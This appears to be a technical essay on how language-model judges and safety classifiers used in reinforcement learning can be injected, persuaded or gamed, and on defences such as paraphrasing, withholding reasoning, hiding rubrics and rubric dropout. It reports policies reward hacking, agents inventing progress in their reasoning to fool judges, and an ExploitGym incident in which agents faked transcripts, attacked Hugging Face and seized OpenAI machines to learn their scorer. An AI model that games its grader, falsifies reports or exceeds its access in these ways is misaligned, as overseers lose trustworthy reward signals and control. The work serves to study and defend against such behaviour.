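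Classifiers and language models read the text they screen, so the text can mislead them. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a statement to phishing emails claiming that they were training examples. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, then missed 62% of the emails it had flagged before, but the same kind of statement made Prompt Guard 2, another Meta classifier, flag more injections. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) makes the general point that a detector built on a language model is vulnerable to the same attacks it is meant to catch.

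An attacker who can see a detector's output does much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a search that received each detector's confidence score and flag succeeded more than 90% of the time against three well-known detectors. If flagged answers earn no reward, a policy in training also gets part of this feedback.

The false alarm rate also varies with the input. Khan and P set thresholds for several warning signals so that each would flag 5% of honest inputs. With a new set of labels and in other languages, the same thresholds flagged 8% to 18% of them. The model's confidence was a poor warning sign, since on one group of injections, 69% of the hijacked answers from one version of Laya had a confidence above 0.9.

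### Rewriting by another model

A rewriting model paraphrases, translates or summarizes the answer while keeping its meaning. This removes exact phrasing, odd characters and imitation headings in one step, without needing a list of known attacks.

The rewriting model has to read an attack before it can remove it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* warns that paraphrasing models often carry out the injected task instead of rewriting it. A developer can limit the damage by giving the rewriter no tools or access to the rubric and checking the length and format of its output. The rewriter could still return praise for the answer, and the judge would receive it from a source the developer trusts.

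A rewrite that preserves the text's meaning also preserves any manipulation contained in that meaning. Luo and colleagues compared seven defences on 183 test cases from ten Jev applications.

| Defence | Decisions changed by the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| Paraphrase | 79.8% |
| Majority of three judgments | 77.6% |
| Mark running through the untrusted text | 77.0% |
| Retokenisation with invisible characters | 76.0% |
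| Reminder to the model | 74.3% |
| Encoding of the untrusted text | 73.8% |
| Delimiters | 68.9% |

The increase with paraphrasing was two cases out of 183, so paraphrasing had no clear effect. Many of the attacks were false statements, such as an invented approval or a report that a check had passed, and a good paraphrase preserves those. Jev isn't a general language model, and the attacks targeted it specifically, so the rates may differ for an ordinary judge.

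Luo and colleagues' retokenisation inserts invisible characters, the same kind of edit that made Laya lose up to 72% of its right answers. It makes all text harder for the judge to read, including the attack, which may explain why retokenisation stops so many attacks in RobustJudge but preserves so little honest grading.

Paraphrasing also rewrites legitimate authoritative language along with injections, according to *PARSE* (2026), a study of defences for agents in professional fields. A carefully worded legal or medical phrase may therefore lose its exact meaning.

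*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured the loss of information in a different task, telling human writing from machine writing. The researchers paraphrased each document five times before scoring it. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random machine text above a random human one, fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The paraphrases reflected the paraphrasing model's style more than the original writer's. A judge grading paraphrased essays for style would have the same difficulty.

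Translation should have similar effects. It would break tricks that depend on particular tokens, but it would also lose wordplay and tone, and a fluent translator might correct the policy's grammar.

### A medical answer reduced to claims

A list of claims is a much more severe summary. Suppose a 67-year-old who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The policy writes 600 words with headings and bold type, sympathises with the patient, and calls its own advice thorough and evidence-based. A second model receives the question and the answer, with instructions to list each medical claim in one plain sentence and leave out everything else. It returns six:

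1. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure.
2. Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective.
3. Taking both can harm the kidneys, and older people are at higher risk.
4. Daily ibuprofen for two weeks is safe for anyone whose kidney test was normal in the past year.
5. Ibuprofen gel puts less of the drug into the bloodstream than tablets do.
6. A person taking both should call a doctor if they pass much less urine than usual.

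The fourth claim is false because a normal test last year doesn't make the combination safe now. The judge receives only the question and this list.

| In the 600-word answer | In the list | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, bold type, sheer length | Nothing | Formatting can't raise the score |
| Praise for its own thoroughness | Nothing | Self-praise can't raise the score |
| A confident tone | Nothing | Tone can't raise the score |
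| The false reassurance about kidney tests | Claim 4 | The judge still has to recognise it as false |
| A kidney warning in plain words near the top | Claim 3 | The judge can check its truth, but not whether the patient would notice or understand it |
| Sympathy for someone who may have to give up a drug that helps | Nothing | The judge can't grade tact |

The false claim may even look more credible in the list, where it has the same plain form as the five true claims. In the original, it might have come with a vague justification that would have made a careful reader suspicious.

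The policy can also adapt to the list. If the judge rewards the number of correct claims, the policy can add true but irrelevant facts about ibuprofen. It can also present self-praise as a medical claim, such as by stating that current guidelines support its advice. The second model would probably keep that sentence, and the judge would have to know the guidelines to reject it.

The second model can also make mistakes. It might drop the words "in older people", which changes the claim, or turn a muddled sentence into a clear and correct one, which gives the policy credit for the second model's knowledge. One check is to require an exact quotation from the answer beside each claim and have ordinary software confirm that the quotation appears in the answer. The judge shouldn't see the quotations, since they would bring back the original wording.

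A developer who cares about clarity and tact can use two judges. One grades accuracy from the list for up to 80 points, and the other grades clarity and tact from the full answer for up to 20. Flattering language or an injection can then affect at most 20 of the 100 points, but a policy that already has the maximum accuracy score would still gain by manipulating the second judge.

### Withholding the reasoning and the report

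An agent writes reasoning as it works, takes actions, produces finished work and often reports on what it did. The harness can pass some of this to the judge and withhold the rest.

A fixed schema passes on only named fields, such as a date, a price or a file path. Software can check that a date field contains a valid date, and a number leaves little room for persuasion. A free-text field remains as open to manipulation as before, and so does a schema that accepts extra fields. Li, Huang and colleagues added forged fields to the structured input that Jev reads. When Jev screened user requests for harmful content, none of eight forgeries got a blocked request through. When it screened emails for phishing, a forged moderation verdict got 19% of the flagged emails through, and adding a second forged verdict from another service raised this to 29%. Forged fields worked when they stated a verdict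 on the content, but not when they only claimed authority. Discarding unexpected fields would stop this attack, although an email could still make the same claim in its text.

Withholding the reasoning is a more common choice, and *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows how unreliable reasoning can affect a verdict. The researchers collected 800 records of agents working on websites, each containing screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning at every step. They had a language model rewrite only the reasoning, so any change in the verdict had to come from the rewriting.

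In one example, the agent had to book a stay starting on March 30 but clicked March 31. In the original reasoning, the agent wrote only that it needed to select March 30. In the rewritten version, it claimed that it had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, changed its verdict from failure to success, although the action showed the wrong date.

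Of the five rewriting strategies, two changed only the style of the reasoning, making it more confident or more careful. The other three invented progress, blamed the website for problems, or redefined the task to fit what the agent had done. Invented progress had the largest effect on average across the nine judges. It raised the false-positive rate of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points, while a confident style typically added 5 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini were more robust, with increases of nearly eight points when the reasoning blamed the website. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and accuracy on the original records didn't predict which judges would be more robust.

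Replacing the screenshots with written descriptions reduced GPT-4o's increase from 27.3 to 17.5 points, so difficulty reading images explains only part of the increase. Judges often accepted a statement in the reasoning without checking it against the action beside it.

In a smaller experiment, the agents actually worked in the chosen style. Two agents based on GPT-5 mini attempted the same 50 web tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to sound confident and play them down. Their true success rates were nearly the same, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points.

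Warning the judge not to trust the reasoning helped somewhat. When the reasoning described invented progress, the warning cut the increase in false positives from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o. Taking a majority vote over more judgments and allowing longer reasoning also helped, but neither solved the problem.

Removing the reasoning closes this route altogether. It also lowered recall, the share of real successes that judges recognised, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. The researchers suggest that judges can't always tell what an action was for without the explanation. Across the remedies, the judges with the fewest false positives also had the lowest recall. The remedies seem to have made judges stricter rather than better at telling invented from real progress.

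Hiding reasoning from the judge also helps keep it informative for developers who want to read it. When the early version of Claude Mythos Preview tried to inject a judge, it identified the injection in its reasoning. If a judge penalised such passages, the policy could learn to leave them out while behaving the same way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes reasoning as a private space where training doesn't punish the model for what it thinks.

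Developers have found it difficult to keep that space private. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs, too. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

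A simple test could catch such leaks. Luo and colleagues put a unique, harmless marker in each input to find out which ones reach Jev, then searched for the markers in what the model received. A developer could similarly put a marker in the reasoning of a test run and stop training if it appears in a judge's prompt.

The most restrictive view shows the judge only the finished work, such as the edited files or the completed booking, without the agent's report. A claim in the report that all the tests passed then can't influence the judge. But the judge also can't grade whether the report was honest, which is one of the things that *sudo L7*'s rubrics check. Finished work can also contain persuasive text, such as a code comment that describes a function as fully tested. Stripping all comments would remove that text, but it would also remove the documentation that good programmers are supposed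 to write.

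## Hiding the rubric from the policy

A developer can keep the rubric secret from the policy, just as they can withhold an agent's reasoning or report from the judge. A policy that can't read the rubric can't add advice to see a doctor just because the rubric awards five points for it. Hidden tests for code use the same approach, and they reduced cheating on contradictory tasks to nearly zero. A rubric is harder to keep secret during training, because the policy learns from thousands of scores that depend on it.

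### What a developer can hide, and from whom

A developer can hide the reference answer, the criteria, their weights, the judge's prompt and the identity of the judge.

| Hidden item | What a policy could do with it | What scores can reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Copy it | Whether a guess matched |
| Criteria | Meet each one with as little work as possible | Which features of an answer raise the score |
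| Weights | Concentrate on the most valuable criteria | How much each feature adds |
| Judge's prompt | Imitate its layout or wording | Which imitations work |
| Identity of the judge | Use weaknesses already known in that model | The judge's weaknesses, whatever its name |

The policy has access only to its prompt and whatever it can find in its environment while it answers. A harness can keep the rubric secret for that attempt by leaving it out of the prompt and copying it into the container only after the policy's turn.

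Training is different because the harness computes every score from the criteria and weights, and the algorithm adjusts the policy based on those scores. A policy can therefore learn to write as if it had read the rubric, even if none of the rubric's text appeared in its prompt. The policies that learned to answer with only "Thought process:" received no information about the judge except its verdicts. A secret judge prompt is also weak protection if its layout is easy to guess, as the null-model study showed with reworded templates.

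The reference answer is the easiest of these to protect. If the correct answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a wrong guess earns nothing, each failed guess rules out only one of the 1,000 possible answers. A rubric gives partial credit, so a single score gives the policy information about several criteria.

### How scores reveal a rubric

Suppose a rubric has ten yes/no criteria whose weights add up to 100:

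score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Someone who can see scores but not the rubric submits a baseline answer and ten variants, each changing one feature. The baseline scores 55. A variant with an added safety warning scores 70, so the warning is worth 15 points. A variant without the bulleted summary scores 47, so the summary is worth 8. The ten differences give the ten weights, so 11 scores are enough to recover the whole rubric. Anyone who knows the weights add to 100 can skip one variant.

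The example assumes that the person has guessed which ten features matter, that each affects only one criterion, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Random errors increase the number of scores needed but don't prevent the person from recovering the rubric. If the judge's scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of σ, and n scores are averaged per answer, the difference between two answers' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With σ at 5 points, averaging 32 scores per answer takes 352 scores instead of 11 and reduces the standard error to 1.25 points, small enough to detect a five-point criterion.

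An all-or-nothing rubric leaks much less at first. If an answer must meet all ten criteria to pass, changing any one feature of an answer that fails two of them won't make it pass. In the worst case, someone probing the rubric has to try all 1,024 combinations of the ten features. But a policy that never passes has nothing to learn from, so such a rubric is a poor reward for hard tasks.

Training produces far more than 352 scores. In the small runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy wrote 256 answers per step for 300 steps, so the judge returned 76,800 verdicts. The policy doesn't have to plan any comparisons, because GRPO makes them within each group of answers. Before the division by the standard deviation, the advantage of answer i is proportional to

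Σ wₖ (sₖᵢ − s̄ₖ)

where sₖᵢ records whether answer i meets criterion k, and s̄ₖ is the share of the group that meets it. If few answers in a group contain a safety warning, an answer that has one gets extra credit in proportion to the weight of that criterion. The policy then writes more warnings, even if it could never state the rule.

### The same leak on leaderboards

Organisers of machine-learning competitions have dealt with a similar leak for years. Participants submit predictions for a test set whose labels are secret, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that participants who submit repeatedly may begin to overfit, tuning their predictions to this particular test set. Their scores then overstate how well they would do on new data.

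Scores can leak test labels as directly as in the rubric example. Suppose the test set has 1,000 yes/no labels. Changing one prediction moves the score up or down by 0.1 percentage points, and the direction shows which label is correct. After 1,001 submissions, a participant knows every label without having built a model.

Organisers often responded by rounding the scores or limiting how often people could submit. Blum and Hardt describe these measures as poorly understood heuristics and propose a more systematic algorithm, the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded to a set precision, only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, changing a single prediction reveals nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder keeps the leaderboard accurate even when each submission depends on earlier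 feedback, and they test it on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) extends the analysis to participants with several accounts. To keep the leaderboard's error within ε when someone holds M accounts, the organiser needs roughly M/ε³ test cases, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error requires eight times as many test cases, and going from one account to ten requires ten times as many.

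The Ladder doesn't transfer easily to training. It returns no new information for most submissions, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer. Rounding alone is possible but only slows the leak. Suppose the harness rounds each score to the nearest 25 points. Meeting a five-point criterion usually leaves the rounded score unchanged, but if the unrounded scores are spread evenly, it raises the rounded score by 25 points about one time in five. The average gain is still five points, and training averages over thousands of answers. Finer scores, such as the expected scores that Liu and colleagues used, also break ties between answers, which gives developers a reason to prefer them.

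Competitions also have a simpler problem. Their metric is usually the right one, and the danger is that a limited test set gives a misleading score, so a larger test set helps. A rubric that leaves out factual accuracy is wrong on every prompt, so a policy can exploit the omission without overfitting to particular prompts. Adding more prompts scored with the same rubric won't stop it.

### A policy that never saw its rubric

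In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The policy received only the user's question, without the rubric or any other instructions. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A medical run made five passes through 12,519 questions, with 16 answers per question in each pass, and produced about a million scores.

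The four main runs differed in subject and judge. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

The policy learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. In the medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for claims that the answer only implied, or for an idea related to the one the rubric asked for.

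A better judge did not fix the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy's answers before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. Frontier judges that had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for conciseness (by 2.91), relevance (1.10), factual correctness (0.85) and overall quality (1.02).

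The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. After training, the policy's answers were 2.8 times as long and contained more claims and more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, since they didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

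The judges without the rubric still had instructions that favoured short answers. They had to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The 78.4% partly reflects those instructions, although they are reasonable for judging medical advice. The result was closer in science, where the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b still won 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

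Reward hacking still occurred in the study even though no policy saw the rubric during training. Hiding the rubric may have reduced it, but the results can't show this because there was no policy that saw the rubric to compare against.

The study also measured how much of the hidden rubric the policy had absorbed. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

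gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

As the gap rises toward zero, the policy writes more like it would if it could read the rubric. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so the policy was learning the hidden criteria from the scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through, about when the panel's scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising, which suggests that the policy was by then learning the judge's mistakes instead of the rubric. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel.

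### Changing the rubric at every step

If a fixed rubric leaks, a developer can try changing it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. The reward becomes

reward = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

where mₖ is 1 if the harness keeps criterion k at that step and 0 if it drops it. The harness always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still grades all of them in one call, so the method costs nothing extra. All the answers to a prompt face the same criteria within a step, since otherwise an answer could win its group just by drawing an easier set.

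The method targets criteria that recur across prompts. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria each, and many were generic, such as a requirement that the answer be well organised. A policy can meet that criterion on every prompt by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Under dropout, the summary earns a reward only at the steps that keep the criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, similarly treat a rubric as one of many that a developer might have written for the prompt, and reward hacking as overfitting to that one version.

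Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, from 1.7B to 8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to questions outside the training data. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, which has rubrics written by physicians, and the science questions came from ResearchQA.

Without dropout, the 8B policy's score from the gold judge on the medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini on the same questions kept rising and reached 72%. Late in the run, the policy was earning about 98% of the available reward on the training questions.

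| Share of criteria dropped (8B policy) | Gold judge, medical | Gold judge, science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

These are averages over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun. The largest gain was 7 points, in science with half the criteria dropped. The researchers tried dropping 60% only on medical questions, where it did half a point worse than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

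Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the gold judge's score in science had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30% of the criteria dropped and 16.4 with 50% dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could afford to run the gold judge would gain more from stopping training early than from dropout.

The medical gains may be due to chance. The researchers ran almost every configuration only once, but they trained the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science results are more convincing because all six runs with dropout beat the corresponding run without it, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

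The mathematics suggests why dropout only slows the process. If the harness drops each criterion independently with probability f, the average lead that an answer has over its group shrinks by a factor of 1 − f. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, which largely cancels this factor. On average, then, training still pushes the policy towards the same criteria with the same relative weights. Dropout mainly adds noise, and its variance for answer i is

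f(1 − f) Σ wₖ² (sₖᵢ − s̄ₖ)²

Because the weights are squared, the noise is greatest when a lead depends on one valuable criterion. Suppose f is 0.5 and an answer leads its group by ten points on a single criterion. Under dropout, its lead is ten points half the time and zero otherwise, so the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 5. An answer that leads by one point on each of ten criteria has the same average but a standard deviation of about 1.6. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less consistent reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, since their experiments don't isolate the mechanism.

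Repeated criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria cover the same thing and the harness drops each one 50% of the time, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises the figure to 50%. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from the 4B medical policy and used the weaker of the two repeated runs. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout was 1.1 points worse.

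### Models that look for the grading rule

The policies in these experiments learned the grading rule from their rewards without looking for it, but more capable agents have searched for grading rules, in one case by breaking into another company's computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Their main motive seemed to be learning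 how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could have submitted correct ones without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a language model would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They spent days trying to deceive this judge, although OpenAI had not set one up.

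Some agents gave up their own tasks to gather information about the scorer. They submitted work containing tripwires that would send data to the other agents when scoring began. Others found ways to falsify the transcript so that it showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found faked command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked.

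Telling the agents the real rule would have removed their reason to investigate the scorer, but it probably wouldn't have made them honest. Many would presumably have submitted the flags they had derived and received full marks. The case is also unusual because OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and had switched off some safeguards for the test.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on July 19 agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared software cache and used it to regain administrator access. They then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines and reached authentication tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's passwords, keys and other secrets. A secret rubric needs ordinary security as well, because an agent that reaches the computer where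 it is stored may be able to read it instead of inferring it from scores.

Reinforcement learning may itself make models focus more on the grader, since it rewards whatever the grader accepts. A model trying to satisfy its grader can act on a guess about what the grader rewards, even if it never sees the real rubric. If the rubric is secret, that guess may be wrong, as it was for the ExploitGym agents, and the developer may not know what the model has guessed. Secrecy can then make the model's behaviour harder to predict without making the model focus less on its score.

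### The case against secrecy

A policy can't deliberately follow criteria it hasn't been shown. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave their untrained model the rubric, its answers met 75% of the medical criteria and 65% of the science criteria by weight, according to the panel. No policy trained without the rubric scored as high at any point. These figures measure how well the answers fit the rubric, not how good they were, and no judges rated the answers without the rubric. If a rubric is bad, a policy that can read it may exploit its flaws faster.

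Even so, many criteria are instructions that belong in the prompt. Yang and colleagues print the rubric for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some of its 16 criteria require a brief answer limited to the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, two medical synonyms that each appear at least twice, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Nobody could infer these requirements from the question, and together they conflict with the brevity requirement. A policy trained on many such rubrics without seeing them can still learn that long answers full of headings and technical terms tend to meet some of the criteria.

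Publishing a rubric would make such flaws easier to find. Shan and Shao see an advantage in rubrics over a single unexplained score because people can read and audit the criteria. If the rubric is secret, only the developer can do that. The audits that found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified depended on access to those tests, and a secret rubric with similar faults could stay in use much longer.

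Developers can instead look for a rubric's gaps before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind Rubric Dropout, presents a system for this called RubricArmor. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still do the task badly. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If the answer gets full marks, a separate judge must confirm that it has a serious defect before a repairing model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

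The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, each with one answer known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. When the researchers removed the instruction to attack the rubric but still had the model write test answers, the rate fell to 72.8%, so the attacks account for much of the improvement. In reinforcement learning, RubricArmor gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings. However, one model played all the roles in building the rubrics, and it may miss gaps that a policy finds over thousands of answers.

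A developer who publishes the criteria should still hide the reference answer, because a policy that sees it can copy it. A final evaluation can also stay secret as long as its scores never enter the reward. If developers consult a gold judge 30 times during a run and keep the version it rates highest, their choice conveys at most five bits of information. But a judge kept out of training can still be fooled, as gpt-oss-120b was by the invented usage policy.

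## Why persuasion cannot be removed by isolating the judge

The invented usage policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b is an example of persuasion, in which an answer's content raises the judge's estimate of it without instructing the judge or making the answer better. Delimiters, cleaning and secrecy change how an answer reaches the judge, or what information the policy model has when writing it. The judge still has to grade the answer by reading it, so persuasion remains possible however well a developer isolates the judge.

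### The argument

The case for this has four steps:

1. The verdict must depend on the answer, or training learns nothing.
2. Without an outside check, the judge has to estimate the answer's quality from its text.
3. An imperfect judge scores some worse answers above better ones.
4. Training makes those answers more common if the policy can reach them.

Simple algebra proves the need for dependence. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and r(y) the average score the judge gives it. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) r(y), by following its gradient, ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). If every answer gets the same average score c, then

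∇J = Σ c ∇π(y) = c ∇ Σ π(y)

= c ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. The judge could still give out different scores at random, but the resulting updates would cancel on average. Real training algorithms aren't perfectly neutral. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model, and they traced this to clipping, a step that limits large updates. Clipping had strengthened habits the model already had, so the improvement didn't come from any information in the scores.

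An outside check is anything relevant that the policy didn't write, such as a test result or a reference answer. Essays, advice and plans often have no outside check, so the judge has only the task, its own knowledge and the text it is grading.

Every judge measured so far makes mistakes, and they do harm when a worse answer scores higher than a better one. A judge that is equally harsh or lenient with every answer does no harm, because training responds only to differences between scores.

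The last step is conditional because training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never writes, and the experiments on exposure showed that policies often fail to find a judge's worst flaws. The argument therefore shows that isolation can't rule out persuasion, because the verdict still depends on the text, but it doesn't predict how much persuasion a training run will produce.

Defences against injection are poorly suited to this problem. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, study language models that examine seized devices, where a suspect may have written much of the evidence. They point out that current defences try to isolate or detect instructions, and a false claim contains none. One detector, for example, adds its own instruction to the prompt and raises an alarm if the untrusted text stops the model from following it. A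 forged chat log that blames someone else would not trigger this detector.

### The comparison with information-flow security

Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that tracks which inputs can affect which outputs. Its central standard is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. Applied to untrusted data, it requires that changing the untrusted input never changes a trusted output:

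f(t, u) = f(t, u′) for all u and u′

Here t is the trusted input, and u and u′ are any two untrusted inputs. A payroll program meets this standard if nothing a visitor types into the company's website can change anyone's salary.

A judge's trusted input is its instructions, the task and the rubric, and its untrusted input is the answer. If the answer could not influence the verdict at all, every answer to a task would get the same score. The gradient would then be zero, and the judge would be useless for training.

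The standard still works for everything except the answer's own score. An answer should not be able to change the rubric, other answers' scores, or the files where the harness records results, and isolation can prevent all of these changes.

Security engineers allow exceptions to noninterference through a step called endorsement, in which a program checks an untrusted value and then treats it as trusted. A booking system might accept a date from an unknown user after confirming that it is a real date in the coming year. This works because the check is simple and exact. An equivalent check for an essay would have to establish whether the essay is good, which is the judge's task.

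Noninterference is all or nothing, but a developer can also limit how much of the answer gets through. If the judge sees only b bits derived from the answer, it can tell apart at most 2ᵇ kinds of answer, because b bits have only 2ᵇ possible values and the judge must treat answers with the same value alike. The gradient then becomes

∇J = Σ rₖ ∇Pₖ

where Pₖ is the probability that the policy's answer is of kind k, and rₖ is the average score for that kind. The reward favours some kinds over others but gives no preference among answers of the same kind. With zero bits there is only one kind, and the gradient is zero again. Ten yes/no facts allow at most 1,024 kinds. A 600-word answer of about 3,600 characters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 28,800 bits, so the limit is far too high to matter.

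Fewer bits leave less room for persuasion, but they also hide differences in quality that the developer may want to reward. The bound doesn't ensure that the bits are true. If the harness passes on a single bit recording whether the agent's report claims that the tests passed, a false report can still set that bit to yes. And if a language model extracts the bits from the answer, the answer can mislead that model instead of the judge.

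### How far persuasive sentences move a judge

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on mathematics, where a solution's tone has no bearing on its correctness. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors for up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. People checked that each solution had a coherent line of reasoning. Judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5 for correctness, with and without an added persuasive passage.

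The study covered 14 judges and reports detailed results for four of them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. These four judges and six benchmarks give 24 cases for each technique.

| Technique | What the added text does | Change in score when it rose | Change over all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Appeals to verdicts the judge supposedly gave earlier | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to repay the writer's effort | +2.3% | +2.2% |
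| Identity | Links approval to the judge's role or values | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Cites an expert's approval | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | States that most people agree | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues average only the cases in which the score rose, which leaves out every case in which persuasion lowered it. The last column averages all their published results for the four judges, and by that measure two of the seven techniques lower the score. The paper describes all the judges as vulnerable, but GPT-4o gave higher scores in only 14 of 42 cases, and its scores fell by 0.7% on average. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six benchmarks.

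Consistency had the clearest effect, raising the score in 22 of 24 cases. A rise of 3.2% is only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The baseline was the bare solution, so some of the change may come from adding any text at all.

Combining persuasion techniques increased their effect. Consistency and identity together raised the smaller Qwen judge's scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for consistency alone. Telling this judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others, and telling it to reason first tended to make the effect worse because its reasoning incorporated the persuasive text.

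Even a small effect on scores can matter in training. If scores within a group of answers have a standard deviation of half a point, raising one answer's score by a tenth of a point adds about 0.2 to its advantage under GRPO. This is far below the 2.5 that an exploit can get when it is the only one accepted in its group, but a sentence that fits any answer could add 0.2 on every problem. The study did not train a policy against these judges, so it did not test whether one would learn to use such sentences.

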